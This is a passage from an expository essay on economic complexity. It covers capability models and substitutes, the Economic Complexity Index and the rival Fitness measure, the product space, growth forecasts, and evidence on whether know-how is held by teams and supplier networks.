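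*Country diversification, product ubiquity, and economic divergence* (2010), an earlier version of Hausmann and Hidalgo's work, estimates that the world has between 23 and 80 capabilities, depending on how finely the trade data divide products. The estimate is not a census of the world's skills, but it does suggest that models with only two or three inputs, such as capital and labour, leave out too much to explain who makes what.

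### When a step has a substitute

The most important objection to these calculations is that people who lack one input often use another. Gomez-Lievano (2018), in *Methods and Concepts in Economic Complexity*, explicitly assumes that capabilities cannot substitute for one another. Kremer assumes that a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Hausmann and Hidalgo accept that substitutes exist and propose to group them. If either glue or nails will do, the capability is "fastening", and a country has it if it has either. They continue grouping until no capability can replace another. Substitutes then no longer break the rule, but the rule becomes true by definition, so no observation could count against it. Grouping also changes the numbers, since a country is more likely to have glue or nails than to have glue.

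Producers can often substitute one whole method for another. Suppose a workshop can join metal either by welding, which needs a welder and a power supply, or by riveting, which needs a riveter and a press. If each of the four inputs is independently available with probability 0.9, welding is possible 81 per cent of the time, but at least one of the two methods is possible 96 per cent of the time.

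Gomez-Lievano gives a formula for the simpler case in which a second source may supply a missing capability. He imagines an entrepreneur who wants to make shoes, which need 10 capabilities, and who can cover two of them herself, design and management. She therefore has any given capability with probability 0.2, and her chance of having all ten is 0.2^10, about one in ten million. If the city around her supplies each capability with probability *r*, and she covers a gap with probability *s*, her chance for a product with *M* capabilities becomes

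(*r* + *s*(1 − *r*))^*M*

In a city with *r* = 0.8, that is 0.84^10, or about 17 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the city's capabilities alone.

The formula also holds if *s* is the chance that a missing step has a substitute. The table shows the results for products with 500 steps in a place that has 99 per cent of the steps.

| Steps that may have a substitute | Chance that a substitute is available | Share of products the place can make |
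|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.7% |
| All 500 | 50% | 8% |
| All 500 | 90% | 61% |
| 450 of the 500 | 90% | 39% |

Even with perfect substitutes for 450 of the steps, the share in the last row could not rise above 61 per cent, because the other 50 steps have no substitutes and 0.99^50 is about 0.61. Neither Kremer nor Hausmann and Hidalgo estimate how often real steps have substitutes, so the percentages in the table are only illustrations. The formula also treats a missing step as being as likely to have a substitute as any other. This is optimistic, because the know-how that a place lacks may be the kind that is hard to replace.

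Redesigning a product can reduce the number of steps needed to make it. Thwaites, for example, could have built a toaster that did not pop up. Cutting a 500-step product to 250 steps raises the share from 0.7 to 8 per cent, about the same gain as finding substitutes for half the gaps. But the simpler product is usually worth less. Kremer's farmer can scatter seed and wait, or build terraces, dig irrigation ditches and raise seedlings in a nursery. Scattering seed has far fewer ways to go wrong but presumably produces a smaller harvest.

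Trade reduces the number of capabilities a country needs to make a product. Shirtmaking once took seven, from design to distribution, and Hausmann and Hidalgo note that many countries can now start with two, cutting and sewing to order. If a country has each capability with probability 0.5, it has a 0.8 per cent chance of having all seven and a 25 per cent chance of having the two it still needs. But this helps only while trade stays open. According to Kremer, McDonald's in Russia could not buy good enough beef locally and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. That filled the gap but left the company with more steps to manage.

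Buyers can also substitute one product for another. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a theory of why incomes differ so much between countries, combines inputs that complement one another in production with consumer goods that easily replace one another. Suppose five designs would meet the same need, and a place has a 37 per cent chance of being able to make each. If their requirements were independent, it would have a 90 per cent chance of being able to make at least one. Designs for the same purpose usually share some requirements, so the true chance would be lower, but people don't need every product to live well.

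Trade data have not settled how strict the all-or-nothing rule should be. Hausmann and Hidalgo's model reproduces the tendency of countries with few exports to sell what many others sell. But it matches the very uneven number of products per country only when each country gets its own *r*, which they acknowledge adds a great many parameters. *Nestedness in complex networks* (2019), a review, reports that a variant with unequal capabilities fits real trade better than the original.

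In *Economic Complexity Unfolded*, Utkovski, Pradier and colleagues (2017) drop the requirement that a country have every capability a product needs. In their model, each capability makes certain exports more likely and the effects add up, so a country can lack one and still export the product. They report that the model matches the number of products each country exports better than rival models do. But their capabilities are patterns that a statistical method found in the export data, not inputs such as welders or ports. A cluster of related exports can fit an additive model even if each factory needs every one of its inputs.

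### A newcomer with most of the know-how

This arithmetic applies to any newcomer, whether a country, a firm or a collective of AI systems. On the strict model, a newcomer with 99 per cent of the know-how can make far less than 99 per cent of products alone, and almost none of those that take many steps. It would lack, on average, five of the steps in a 500-step product. It could buy those five from others, but if they stopped selling, the newcomer's 99 per cent share of the work would not stop it from losing nearly all its 500-step products.

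Which capabilities a newcomer lacks matters as much as how many. In a hypothetical world of 500 capabilities where each product needs 100, a newcomer that lacks five can make about a third of all products if products draw on capabilities at random. If the five gaps all belong to one specialised trade, so that the same fifth of products needs all five, it can make 80 per cent. If one of the gaps is electric power, it can make hardly any modern products. The number of missing capabilities is therefore a poor guide to how dependent the newcomer is. A list of the gaps, with the products that need each one and the available substitutes, would be much better.

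The newcomer also has the strongest reason to fill its gaps, because a capability is worth more to someone who already has many others. A country with 40 capabilities gains too little from a 41st to bother acquiring it, but the last few are extremely valuable to someone who has nearly all of them. Any that come only with practice could still take years to acquire.

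## Estimating a country's know-how from what it makes

Nobody can list a country's capabilities, so researchers estimate them from its exports, which customs offices record. One such estimate, the Economic Complexity Index (ECI), ranks countries by the kinds of products they specialise in. The method goes back to Hidalgo and Hausmann's *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, which compares a country to a bucket of Lego, with capabilities as the bricks and products as the models. Even without looking into the bucket, someone can work out a good deal about the bricks from the models a child builds, especially after seeing what other children build.

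The number of products a country exports is a poor guide to its know-how on its own. Malaysia and Pakistan were each significant exporters of 104 products, but an average of 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, against 27.5 for Pakistan's. The countries that shared Malaysia's exports were also more diversified, exporting 163 products on average, against 142 for those that shared Pakistan's. Hidalgo and Hausmann conclude that Malaysia had more capabilities, and they attribute Pakistan's long list of exports to its large population. The rarity of a country's exports is also a poor guide on its own. Few countries export rough diamonds, but those countries share diamond deposits and may have very little know-how.

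### From an export table to a score

The calculation starts from a table of export values with a row for each country and a column for each product. These values mostly reflect size. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) gives the example of India, which exports more medicines than Denmark, a far smaller country.

To remove the effect of size, economists use revealed comparative advantage (RCA), a ratio that Béla Balassa introduced in 1965:

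RCA = (product's share of the country's exports) ÷ (product's share of world exports)

If shoes make up 5 per cent of a country's exports and 2 per cent of world trade, the country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in shoes is 2.5. A country with an RCA of at least 1 counts as specialising in the product and gets a 1 in a new table, while any other country gets a 0.

This yes-or-no table discards a lot of information, but it also limits the effect of the extreme ratios that small countries and small markets produce. The cut-off at 1 is a convention. Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2017), in *Interpreting Economic Complexity*, tried others and found that the ECI's correlation with income per head was highest for cut-offs between 0.5 and 2. The Harvard Growth Lab, which publishes annual complexity rankings, now uses a graded score between 0 and 1.

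The next step is circular. A country's complexity is the average complexity of the products it specialises in, and a product's complexity is the average complexity of the countries that specialise in it. The product's score is the Product Complexity Index (PCI):

ECI of country *c* = average PCI of the products in which *c* specialises

PCI of product *p* = average ECI of the countries that specialise in *p*

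One way to solve this is to give the countries arbitrary scores, average them to get product scores, average those to get new country scores, and repeat. But repeated averaging pulls the scores together until every country has the same one. Equal scores satisfy both definitions but don't show which countries have more know-how.

But some differences between countries fade more slowly than others. An eigenvector is a set of scores that keeps its proportions through each round of averaging, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which each round shrinks it. Equal scores are the first eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1, because averaging doesn't change them. The ECI is the second eigenvector, which has the next largest eigenvalue and so describes the difference between countries that fades most slowly. Researchers usually subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so that an average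 country scores 0.

### Five economies and six products

Hidalgo and Stojkoski give a small example in which the most diversified economy is not the most complex. Letters replace their row numbers here.

| Economy | Products it specialises in | Number of products | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −1 |
| E | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −1 |

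A round of averaging confirms the scores. A, B and C make products 4 to 6, so each of those products scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or two thirds. Products 1 to 3 score minus two thirds. Averaging again gives A and B two thirds, D and E minus two thirds, and C, which makes all six products, 0. Each score is two thirds of what it was, so their proportions are unchanged. C makes twice as many products as any other country but scores in the middle, because it shares half of its products with A and B and the other half with D and E.

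C is an unusual case, though, because its chance of having the one capability that matters in the model is exactly average. It therefore exports every product in the same proportion as the world does, so its RCA is exactly 1 for every product, which counts as specialising in everything under the rule. With a slightly better chance of having the capability, C would specialise only in products 4 to 6, like A and B. The example illustrates the arithmetic clearly, but we shouldn't expect to find a real country like C.

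The table also doesn't show that A and B are the more capable pair. Reversing all the signs gives an equally valid eigenvector, with D and E on top. Hidalgo and Stojkoski know which pair is more capable because they wrote the model. With real data, researchers have to use other information about the countries to choose the signs.

### The product space

The ECI reduces a country to one number, while a companion method keeps the detail and estimates which new products are within the country's reach. *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues, 2007) introduced this method before the ECI was developed. The method assumes that if two products need similar skills, institutions or infrastructure, the same countries will tend to export both. The proximity of two products is the smaller of two probabilities: that a country specialising in the first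 also specialises in the second, and the reverse. Suppose 30 countries specialise in wine, 20 in grapes and 15 in both. Half of the wine countries also specialise in grapes, and three quarters of the grape countries also specialise in wine, so the proximity is 0.5.

Hidalgo and colleagues calculated this proximity for every pair of 775 products and drew the result as a network, the product space. Most pairs are far apart, with 65 per cent of proximities below 0.2. Machinery, metal products and chemicals form a dense core. Fishing, farming, mining and garments are nearer the edge, where poor countries' exports tend to be.

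They then tested whether countries move to nearby products. For each country and each product it barely exported in 1990, they calculated density, the share of the surrounding network that the country already occupied, weighted by proximity. They compared countries that had come to specialise in the product by 1995 with those that hadn't. For 79 per cent of products, density was higher among the countries that made the move. A country whose closest existing product was at a proximity of 0.1 had almost no chance of moving to the new product within five years. At a proximity of 0.8, the chance was about 15 per cent.

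This is the evidence for relatedness, the extent to which a new activity needs capabilities that a place already uses. It also suggests that a country's starting position matters. Hidalgo and colleagues simulated countries that could move repeatedly to any product above a given proximity. At a threshold of 0.55, both Chile and South Korea reached the core, but Korea got there much faster. At 0.6, Chile spread very slowly while Korea filled the core in four rounds, and at 0.65 Chile could not move at all.

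The simulations assume a sharp limit on how far a country can jump between products, which real countries don't have. Proximity also doesn't show why countries export certain products together. Two fruits may appear in the same export baskets because they grow in the same climate, which is not something a country can learn. Hidalgo and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that lets them avoid deciding in advance which causes matter.

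### Predicting growth

Complexity and income are closely correlated. In 2021, differences in the ECI accounted for 68 per cent of the differences in income per head that remained after adjusting for natural resources, according to slides by the Harvard Growth Lab (2024). But this could be because rich countries can afford better schools and ports, so a more telling test is whether the index predicts growth.

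*The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* tested whether complexity predicts growth by regressing a country's growth in income per head on its initial income and its complexity. Countries that were more complex than their income suggested grew faster from 1985 to 2005. The result held when Hidalgo and Hausmann split the period into two decades or four five-year periods, and when they allowed each country its own fixed growth rate. Their measures also predicted growth better than standard indices of export concentration.

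The *Atlas* associates a one standard deviation increase in complexity with about 1.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, which over twenty years would make a country about 37 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been. Hausmann and colleagues claimed that the ECI was ten times as accurate as the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index at predicting a decade's growth, but the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy if the competitiveness index is a poor forecaster.

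A forecast published in advance is a harder test than a regression on past data. The Harvard Growth Lab's *Growth Projections and Complexity Rankings* forecasts faster growth for countries whose complexity is high for their income, and slower growth for those that are "too rich" for their complexity. The 2011 edition of the *Atlas* used a similar method to forecast growth per head to 2020, and ranked China, India and Thailand highest, Ukraine seventh and Mexico tenth. China and India grew fast, but Mexico grew slowly and Ukraine hardly grew at all after war began there in 2014. Wars cannot be predicted from export data, and ten countries are too few to show whether the method works.

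Later studies have refined the index more often than they have rejected it. *Improving the Economic Complexity Index* (2017) used data from 1973 to 2013 to test a variant called ECI+, which measures a country's total exports and corrects them for how difficult each product is to export. ECI+ predicted growth better than the original index in most of the statistical models. The OEC, an online platform for trade data, adds a second index for technology in its *Economic Complexity Economic Growth Forecast (2032)*. The combined model explains almost 4 percentage points more of the variation in growth between countries than a model that uses trade alone. But that figure measures the model's fit to data from 1999 to 2021, and its forecast period still has years left.

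The pattern is less clear for places within a country. Fritz and Manduca (2019), in *The Economic Complexity of US Metropolitan Areas*, calculated complexity from data on about 125 million jobs between 2007 and 2015. Los Angeles, New York and Chicago ranked highest, and more complex areas had higher incomes. But these areas suffered more in the Great Recession, so high complexity went with worse growth over those years. The period is short and includes an unusual crisis, which makes it a weak test of a theory about growth over decades.

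### Fitness, the rival measure

A group of physicists in Rome objects to the averaging. In *A New Metrics for Countries' Fitness and Products' Complexity* (2012), Tacchella, Cristelli and colleagues argue that successful countries export almost everything, so their presence among a product's exporters is uninformative. According to *Enhancing countries' fitness with recommender systems on the international trade network* (2019), the United States exported 775 of 786 products between 2001 and 2015. An exporter that makes few other products is far more informative, because if even that country can make the product, it can't require much know-how.

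Tacchella and colleagues therefore replace both averages. A country's Fitness is the sum of the complexities of its products. A product's complexity is

1 ÷ (1/*F*₁ + 1/*F*₂ + …)

where the *F*s are the Fitness scores of its exporters, so the weakest exporter dominates. If two exporters have Fitness scores of 0.2 and 15, the product's complexity is 0.197, while exporters with scores of 10 and 15 give 6. Simple averages would be 7.6 and 12.5, which are not even a factor of two apart.

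Summing the complexity of a country's products instead of averaging it also changes which countries score well. Suppose a country specialises in two products of complexity 2 and then adds one of complexity 0, without losing the others. Its average falls from 2 to about 1.3, although it can now make more. A sum cannot fall when a country adds a product. This is a fair objection to averaging, but RCA weakens it somewhat. A simple product only enters the yes-or-no table if it takes an above-average share of the country's exports, which is less likely in a country that exports a lot of complex products.

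One false entry can ruin a product's score under the Fitness method, because the weakest exporter dominates. If a clerk's error added an exporter with a Fitness of 0.2 to the product that scored 6, its complexity would fall to about 0.19. *A new and stable estimation method of country economic fitness* (2018) also concludes that Fitness is, to a first approximation, a measure of how many products a country exports. That may not be a defect, since *Machine-learned patterns suggest that diversification drives economic development* (2018) found that countries appear to become richer after they diversify. If so, a simple count of products might capture much of what matters for growth, and the ECI's extra calculations would need to be shown to add something useful.

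Comparisons have not shown either measure to be better overall. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015) found Fitness better at ranking countries and products by their importance in the trade network, which is a different task from predicting growth. Fritz and Manduca found little difference between the rival formulas in American data, and their results depended more on how they decided whether an industry counted as present in a city.

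### A sorting of similar countries

Mealy and colleagues raise the more basic question of what the ECI measures. Suppose each pair of countries is joined by a link whose strength depends on how many products they share, with rare products counting for more. Spectral clustering, a standard technique, divides such a network into two balanced groups while keeping the total strength of the links between them as low as possible. Mealy and colleagues proved that the ECI is the approximate solution this technique gives. Countries with positive scores go into one group and those with negative scores into the other, and countries with similar exports get similar scores.

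They also corrected a common description of the ECI as a measure of diversity. If each country's ECI (before standardising) is multiplied by its number of products, the results always add up to zero. In the five-economy example, the sum is 3 + 3 + 0 − 3 − 3. The two can still be correlated, and in trade data diversified countries tend to have a higher ECI. But among British local authorities, areas with a higher ECI had less diverse industries, and among American states the ECI was unrelated to the diversity of occupations. In both cases, a higher ECI still went with higher earnings or output per head.

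In the rankings behind these results, "complex" can mean something far from its everyday sense. Among British industries, reinsurance and fund management ranked as the most complex, while basic iron and steel was in the bottom ten. Among American occupations, lawyers ranked first, and actors, producers and directors second. Welders were in the bottom ten, along with a catch-all group of production workers that includes semiconductor processors. Few people would say that an actor has more know-how than a welder. Actors score higher because they work in states such as California and New York, while welding is a bigger employer in poorer states. An economy built from nothing would need welders and steel long before it needed reinsurance.

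Mealy and colleagues think the index captures what kinds of things rich and poor places do, which a count of products misses. But their result means that calling the score "complexity" is an interpretation that the mathematics alone does not support. Export data don't even split cleanly into two groups, since countries with low scores export quite varied things.

### What export data miss

Exports are a partial record of what people in a country can do. Haircuts, hospital care and house-building are rarely exported, and many trade tables omit services altogether. A country could have excellent surgeons and builders without any effect on its score. Fritz and Manduca avoided this problem by using data on jobs instead of exports.

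Exports can also make a country look more capable than it is. A country that only cuts and sews shirts to order still appears in the table as an exporter of shirts. Fritz and Manduca write that the underlying assumption is that the methods two places use to make the same product differ less than the methods one place uses to make two different products. They call this very hard to test. The assumption is probably safe for shirts and cement but doubtful for broad categories such as electronics, where one country may design the chips and another may do the final assembly.

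A product might also come from only a few places because trade is easy, so a handful of factories may be enough to supply everyone even if many other places could make it. Fritz and Manduca raise this concern about the United States, which has no internal trade barriers, but a similar problem must arise in world trade for products that are made in large factories and are cheap to ship.

### The 2025 reply

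Hidalgo and Stojkoski answer the charge that the ECI is arbitrary by deriving it from a theory of production. They return to the Scrabble model, where *r* is the chance that an economy has a capability and *q* the chance that a product requires it. They make output proportional to the chance that nothing required is missing, which for a single capability is 1 − *q*(1 − *r*). They then apply the same steps as the empirical researchers do. An economy's RCA in a product turns out to be at least 1 whenever

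(*r* − average *r*) × (*q* − average *q*) ≥ 0

Economies that are more likely than average to have the capability therefore specialise in products that need it more than average, and the other economies specialise in the rest. The second eigenvector separates the two groups. On this account, the clusters that Mealy and colleagues described are real and differ in capability.

With many capabilities there is no neat formula, so Hidalgo and Stojkoski simulated 100 economies, 1,000 products and 10 capabilities. The ECI ranked the economies exactly by *r*. The number of products, however, peaked in economies with an *r* of about 0.8, because the most capable economies produced so much in the demanding products that simple ones made up a below-average share of their output. This fits the high scores of small, specialised countries such as Singapore, Switzerland and Finland. The ECI still worked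 when each economy's chances of having the different capabilities were 60 per cent random, but stopped working at around 65 per cent.

The simulations also help justify the crude yes-or-no table. When economies differed greatly in size, an index calculated directly from output failed. When noise also made up 30 per cent of output, an index calculated from the RCA ratios failed too. The ECI worked in both cases, as did an index based on the logarithms of the ratios.

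The ECI recovers capabilities if the world works like the model, which requires the production formula to have the right form. If output were the economy's strength multiplied by the product's ease, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, every RCA would equal 1 and the ECI could not rank countries. Hidalgo and Stojkoski argue that since the ECI does produce meaningful rankings, real production must follow a different formula. This reasoning assumes that the index works, which critics dispute, although the growth regressions lend the index some independent support.

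They also show that the theory doesn't determine whether demanding products rank high or low. Under another formula, in which a baseline of output limits how far weak economies fall behind in demanding products, capable economies specialise in the less demanding ones. The ECI still separates capable from less capable economies, but the easy products would have a high PCI. Their case that a high PCI indicates a demanding product therefore rests on the choice of model, supported by common knowledge that aircraft are harder to produce than cotton.

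The most important assumption is that capabilities come in bundles, so an economy likely to have one is likely to have most others. Hidalgo and Stojkoski also simulated a world in which every economy has the same average chance of having a capability but different strengths, and they say that describing economies there as more or less complex is not useful. The network of research fields looks like that world. It forms a ring that runs from medicine to biology to chemistry and eventually through neuroscience back to medicine. The product space has a core and an edge, which their model reproduces when capabilities come in bundles. This is decent evidence that the assumption holds for exports. It is also a reason not to use the index where there is no such core, even though the calculation still yields a second eigenvector.

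Two studies connect the ECI to something closer to real capabilities. Hidalgo and Hausmann counted the different occupations that American industries use to make each product, and found that the exports of diversified countries required more occupations on average. They had to assume that other countries make products the same way American industries do. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) inferred a set of capabilities for each country, and found correlations above 0.5 between the ECI and both the number of capabilities and their average complexity. This is moderate support, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation and the capabilities are themselves estimates from a model.

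### Questions the index leaves open

Even if the reply is entirely right, the ECI only ranks countries. Researchers set its average to zero each year, so if every country doubled its know-how and the pattern of specialisation stayed the same, no score would change. A country can also learn a great deal and still fall in the ranking if others learn faster. The index therefore doesn't estimate how much know-how exists or how much a given set of products requires.

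The index also doesn't show where in a country the know-how is held. A thousand local firms and one foreign-owned plant with imported managers could produce the same export data. Some of what the index measures may not be know-how. *How the Taxonomy of Products Drives the Economic Development of Countries* (2014) counts infrastructure, efficient administration, mild taxes and even demography as capabilities. A newcomer that learned everything the local engineers know would still lack infrastructure such as ports.

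The estimates also don't show how fast a newcomer could learn. Hidalgo and Hausmann state that their method does not explain how countries accumulate capabilities. The closest figure comes from the product space, where a country had a 15 per cent chance of moving into a very close product within five years. But that figure is an average over countries in the 1990s, and it combines the time people need to learn a trade with the time it takes to raise money, build a factory and find buyers. A newcomer that was faster at only one of these might still have to wait for the others.

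## What teams and supplier networks know that no member knows

Export data do not show where in a country the know-how is held, and some of it may lie in the links between people. Hidalgo takes this view of teams in his Thought Economics interview. His example is Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer whom the United States brought over with his entire team in Operation Paperclip after the Second World War. Hidalgo said that "the team was the vessel for the knowledge."

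If he is right, a country that hired the same engineers one by one and put them to work with strangers would get less know-how than a country that brought over the whole team. On the rival reading, individuals hold all the know-how, and the links between them work like a directory that helps people find whoever knows what they need. A directory is useful, but it is easy to copy and adds nothing to what the people listed in it know how to do.

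### An ironworks in Ukraine

Hidalgo's other example is John Hughes, a Welsh ironmaster who sailed to the Russian Empire in 1870 and founded an ironworks at what is now Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Hidalgo says Hughes needed seven ships and over 100 people just to make pig iron, the crude iron that comes out of a blast furnace. He thinks Yachay, a city Ecuador planned as a centre for many technologies at once, would have needed 300 ships full of people.

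The voyage fits the idea that know-how moves with people, but it can't show that Hughes's team knew more than its members did. The BBC's *Hughesovka* reports eight ships and about 100 workers with their families. Herald.Wales adds that the ships carried all the equipment for a metal works, which cast its first pig iron in 1872. Hughes therefore moved machinery and skilled individuals along with whatever the team knew collectively. A fair comparison would need a second ironworks with the same machinery and a hundred equally skilled workers who had never worked together.

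### New firms in Brazil

*The role of industry, occupation, and location specific knowledge* (Jara-Figueroa, Jun and colleagues, 2018) studies pioneer firms in Brazil, meaning new firms in an industry that had been absent from their region for at least two years. It uses employment records that cover about 97 per cent of the country's formal labour market and follow more than 30 million workers a year from job to job. Of the roughly 500,000 new firms a year, only 3,000 to 4,000 were pioneers. A pioneer has no existing staff to learn from, so its first hires bring its initial stock of know-how.

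Jara-Figueroa and colleagues looked at the jobs these people had held in the previous two years. A former teller at a telecommunications company, for example, had experience of the telecommunications industry and of work as a teller. They scored how related each kind of experience was to the new job, based on how often workers moved between the two industries or occupations. They also recorded schooling and the share of hires who had already worked in the region.

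About 60 per cent of pioneers whose hires had no related industry experience were still operating in the third year, compared with over 85 per cent of those whose hires had an average industry relatedness above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures leave out firms that did not last two years, so survival among all pioneers was lower. After adjusting for industry, region, year, firm size and wages, a one-standard-deviation increase in industry experience was associated with a chance of survival about 5 percentage points higher. The association was about half as strong for local experience and not statistically significant for occupational experience or schooling.

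The estimated effect of occupational experience on survival was 0.035 for both the 1,632 pioneers and the 284,369 other new firms, measured as the change in the log odds of survival per standard deviation of experience. It was statistically significant only for the other firms, where the estimate was much more precise, so the difference in significance doesn't show that occupational experience matters less for pioneers. The estimated effect of industry experience was larger for pioneers, at 0.457 compared with 0.091 for the others.

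Better firms might attract better hires. To address this, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues used differences in the supply of experienced workers that were unrelated to the new firm. For example, when car-making booms nationally, a new motorcycle firm in a car-making region finds fewer suitable workers to hire. Using only such differences, they estimated that industry experience affected the growth of surviving pioneers nearly three times as much as their ordinary method had suggested. The estimate was only just statistically significant, and they present this test for growth but not for survival.

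Much of what an experienced hire brings could be in that person's head. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues describe a salesperson who moves from garments to business software. She can still form a relationship with a client, but she may misunderstand what the client needs and what her own engineers can build. When they set aside each firm's most experienced hire, the experience of the other hires still mattered. So the know-how was spread over several people, but each of them may simply have held a share of it.

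They concede that hires from a related industry may also bring contacts, such as customers and reliable workers, and that their data cannot separate contacts from skills. But the records follow each worker from one workplace to the next, so a sharper test might compare pioneers whose hires had already worked together with pioneers whose hires had similar experience from different workplaces. If the links between people matter in themselves, the pioneers that hired former colleagues should do better.

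### Colleagues whose skills fit together

Swedish records provide similar evidence about established workplaces. In *The value of complementary co-workers*, Neffke (2019) examined whether people earn more when their colleagues know different but useful things. He used registers that cover everyone in Sweden from 2001 to 2010 and sorted workers into 491 educational tracks, such as a college degree in accounting.

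Neffke called two educational tracks synergistic if people with those educations worked in the same places more often than chance would predict, and substitutes if they led to the same occupations. Doctors and medical secretaries, for example, often work together but can't do each other's jobs. He measured how complementary a worker's colleagues were by averaging their synergy with the worker and removing the part that substitutability could explain. He estimated these relationships from a random 75 per cent of workers and studied wages in the other 25 per cent, keeping only men aged 20 to 60 with a specialised education and a private-sector job.

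Workers at the 90th percentile for synergy earned 18.1 per cent more than those at the 10th, after adjusting for substitutability, age, level of education and workplace size. Workers at the 90th percentile for substitutability earned 4.8 per cent less than those at the 10th. Among college graduates, the wage gap associated with synergy was 47.7 per cent, nearly as large as the average 54 per cent gain from having a college degree instead of only primary education. The gain from a degree was 88 per cent for graduates in the fifth of workers with the most complementary colleagues, but only 18 per cent for those in the bottom fifth.

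Talented people may end up on good teams, so Neffke compared the same worker's wages in different years. The effects kept the same signs, as they did when he compared people within one workplace. Still, nobody assigned these workers to colleagues at random, and wages depend on bargaining power as well as productivity. When he tried to isolate the causal effect with a statistical method similar to the one in the Brazilian study, he found larger effects.

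Even a fully causal effect would not mean that the know-how lies in the links between workers. As Neffke points out, an anaesthetist's skills are of little value without a surgical team. But she still has those skills when she is away from the team. In Kremer's model, a weak worker lowers the value of everyone else's work, so wages depend on colleagues even though all the skill belongs to individuals. Neffke's study is therefore strong evidence for complementarity but little evidence about where the know-how is held.

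He also found that workers' colleagues became more complementary for about 20 years after the workers left education, with most of the improvement in the first 5 to 10. People moved to jobs where their training fitted better and left jobs where it didn't. If the links between specialists are only a directory, workers need a large part of their careers to search it.

### Learning who knows what

Psychologists can control who works with whom, unlike researchers who rely on employment records. They use the term transactive memory for what each member of a group knows plus the group's shared awareness of who knows what. Daniel Wegner, who first analysed it, was especially interested in couples. One partner may remember birthdays while the other remembers how the boiler works, and each knows to ask the other.

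Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, training some in groups of three and others individually. A week later, the groups stayed together and the people who had trained alone were put into new groups of three. Each group then had to recall the procedure and build a radio. The groups that had trained together remembered more and built better radios. The researchers concluded from videotapes that this was mainly because the members had learned who knew what. In related work on the same task, researchers looked for three signs of this learning: members specialising in different parts of the procedure, working together smoothly, and trusting one another's knowledge of radios.

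Groups that train together also get used to one another in other ways, so two changes would make the experiment more informative. One is to train people in groups and then reshuffle them. Each person would still know as much about radios, so any loss in performance must come from breaking up the group. The other is to train people separately and then give them written information about one another's skills. If the links between members are only a directory of who knows what, this should close the gap.

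Moreland and his colleagues later tried both. Reshuffled groups lost the advantage of having trained together. People who had trained separately but received the written information did about as well as groups that had trained together. The benefit therefore depended on being in a particular group, as Hidalgo's view implies, but a few lines of writing could replace training together, as the directory reading predicts. Three people assembling a radio kit are an easy case, though. Surgeons and nurses who have worked together for years may have adjusted to one another in ways that a list of skills would not capture.

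Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Lewis and Herndon (2011) reviewed laboratory and field research since the radio experiment and reported a consistently positive relationship between transactive memory and group performance. *The Effect of Transactive Memory and Collective Efficacy on Aircrew Performance*, a thesis with one laboratory study and two field studies, found a positive relationship in all three, but none was statistically significant.

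Other experiments suggest that a group's performance depends mostly on its members' individual ability. *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving* studied 376 managers and business students in 80 groups. They worked on the Moon Survival problem, ranking pieces of equipment by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the moon. Training individuals raised both members' ability and group performance by 0.6 standard deviations. But one well-informed person could do this task alone, so the links between members had little chance to matter.

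In 1989, Michaelsen, Watson and Black went further, arguing that experienced groups doing relevant tasks for real rewards could outperform their best member, and even any combination of their members' individual abilities. *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* used computer simulations to argue that the 1989 data almost certainly did not show this, and that the groups had performed much like ordinary laboratory groups. Michaelsen and colleagues published a reply, but the dispute is a reason to be cautious about the idea that a team knows things that its members, taken together, do not.

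The claim that know-how lies in the links can therefore mean two things. The stronger version is that a team has know-how that is in nobody's head, and none of these studies gives good evidence of that. The more modest version, which the radio experiments support, is that part of what each person knows is about particular colleagues, such as which of them can solder or whose measurements need checking. This knowledge is in people's heads, but it becomes much less useful when they leave the group, so an employer who hires them one at a time gains little from it.

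### A network that no firm can see

Neffke's measure covers people who share a workplace. He notes that a cotton farmer and a tailor also have complementary skills, but a long chain of firms connects them, and they may never know of each other.

Pichler, Diem and colleagues (2023), in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks*, estimate that the world has more than 300 million firms connected by about 13 billion supply links, an average of about 43 suppliers per firm. Economists call this web of buyers and suppliers a production network.

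A firm can observe only its direct suppliers and customers. If each of its 43 suppliers had 43 suppliers, and each of those had 43 more, the firm would depend on about 80,000 others within three steps but buy directly from only 43. The real number is usually smaller because supply chains overlap, and 43 is an average; some firms have tens of thousands of direct suppliers. But the firm's managers could not list the companies behind most of what they buy, just as Read's pencil-makers could not list the people behind a pencil.

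Tax offices sometimes see more of a supply network than the firms in it do. Some countries that charge value-added tax (VAT) record it for each sale between businesses, and researchers have used these records to map virtually all domestic trade between firms in Belgium, Chile, Hungary, Kenya and several other countries. But the maps stop at national borders, and the United States does not collect VAT. Large commercial databases cover over 200,000 firms, but that is less than 0.1% of all firms, and they are biased towards big listed companies.

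The production network contains a great deal of information about who can supply what to whom, and nobody has it all in one place. This is not know-how that individuals lack, because the people at either end of each link, such as a purchasing manager and a sales manager, know about that link. Some links are also predictable. Pichler and colleagues explain that a firm is more likely to buy from another if the two are close together and have complementary products, and that researchers can train algorithms to recognise pairs that probably trade. To the extent that such predictions work, the links add little information beyond what the firms make and where they are.

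### The 2011 earthquake

If a link only tells a firm where to find a supplier, a firm that loses one could look up another and carry on. Japan's 2011 earthquake tested how easily firms could do this. It directly affected four prefectures in one region and struck firms there regardless of how well they were doing, so any harm to their trading partners elsewhere probably came through the links between them. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) used the earthquake for this reason.

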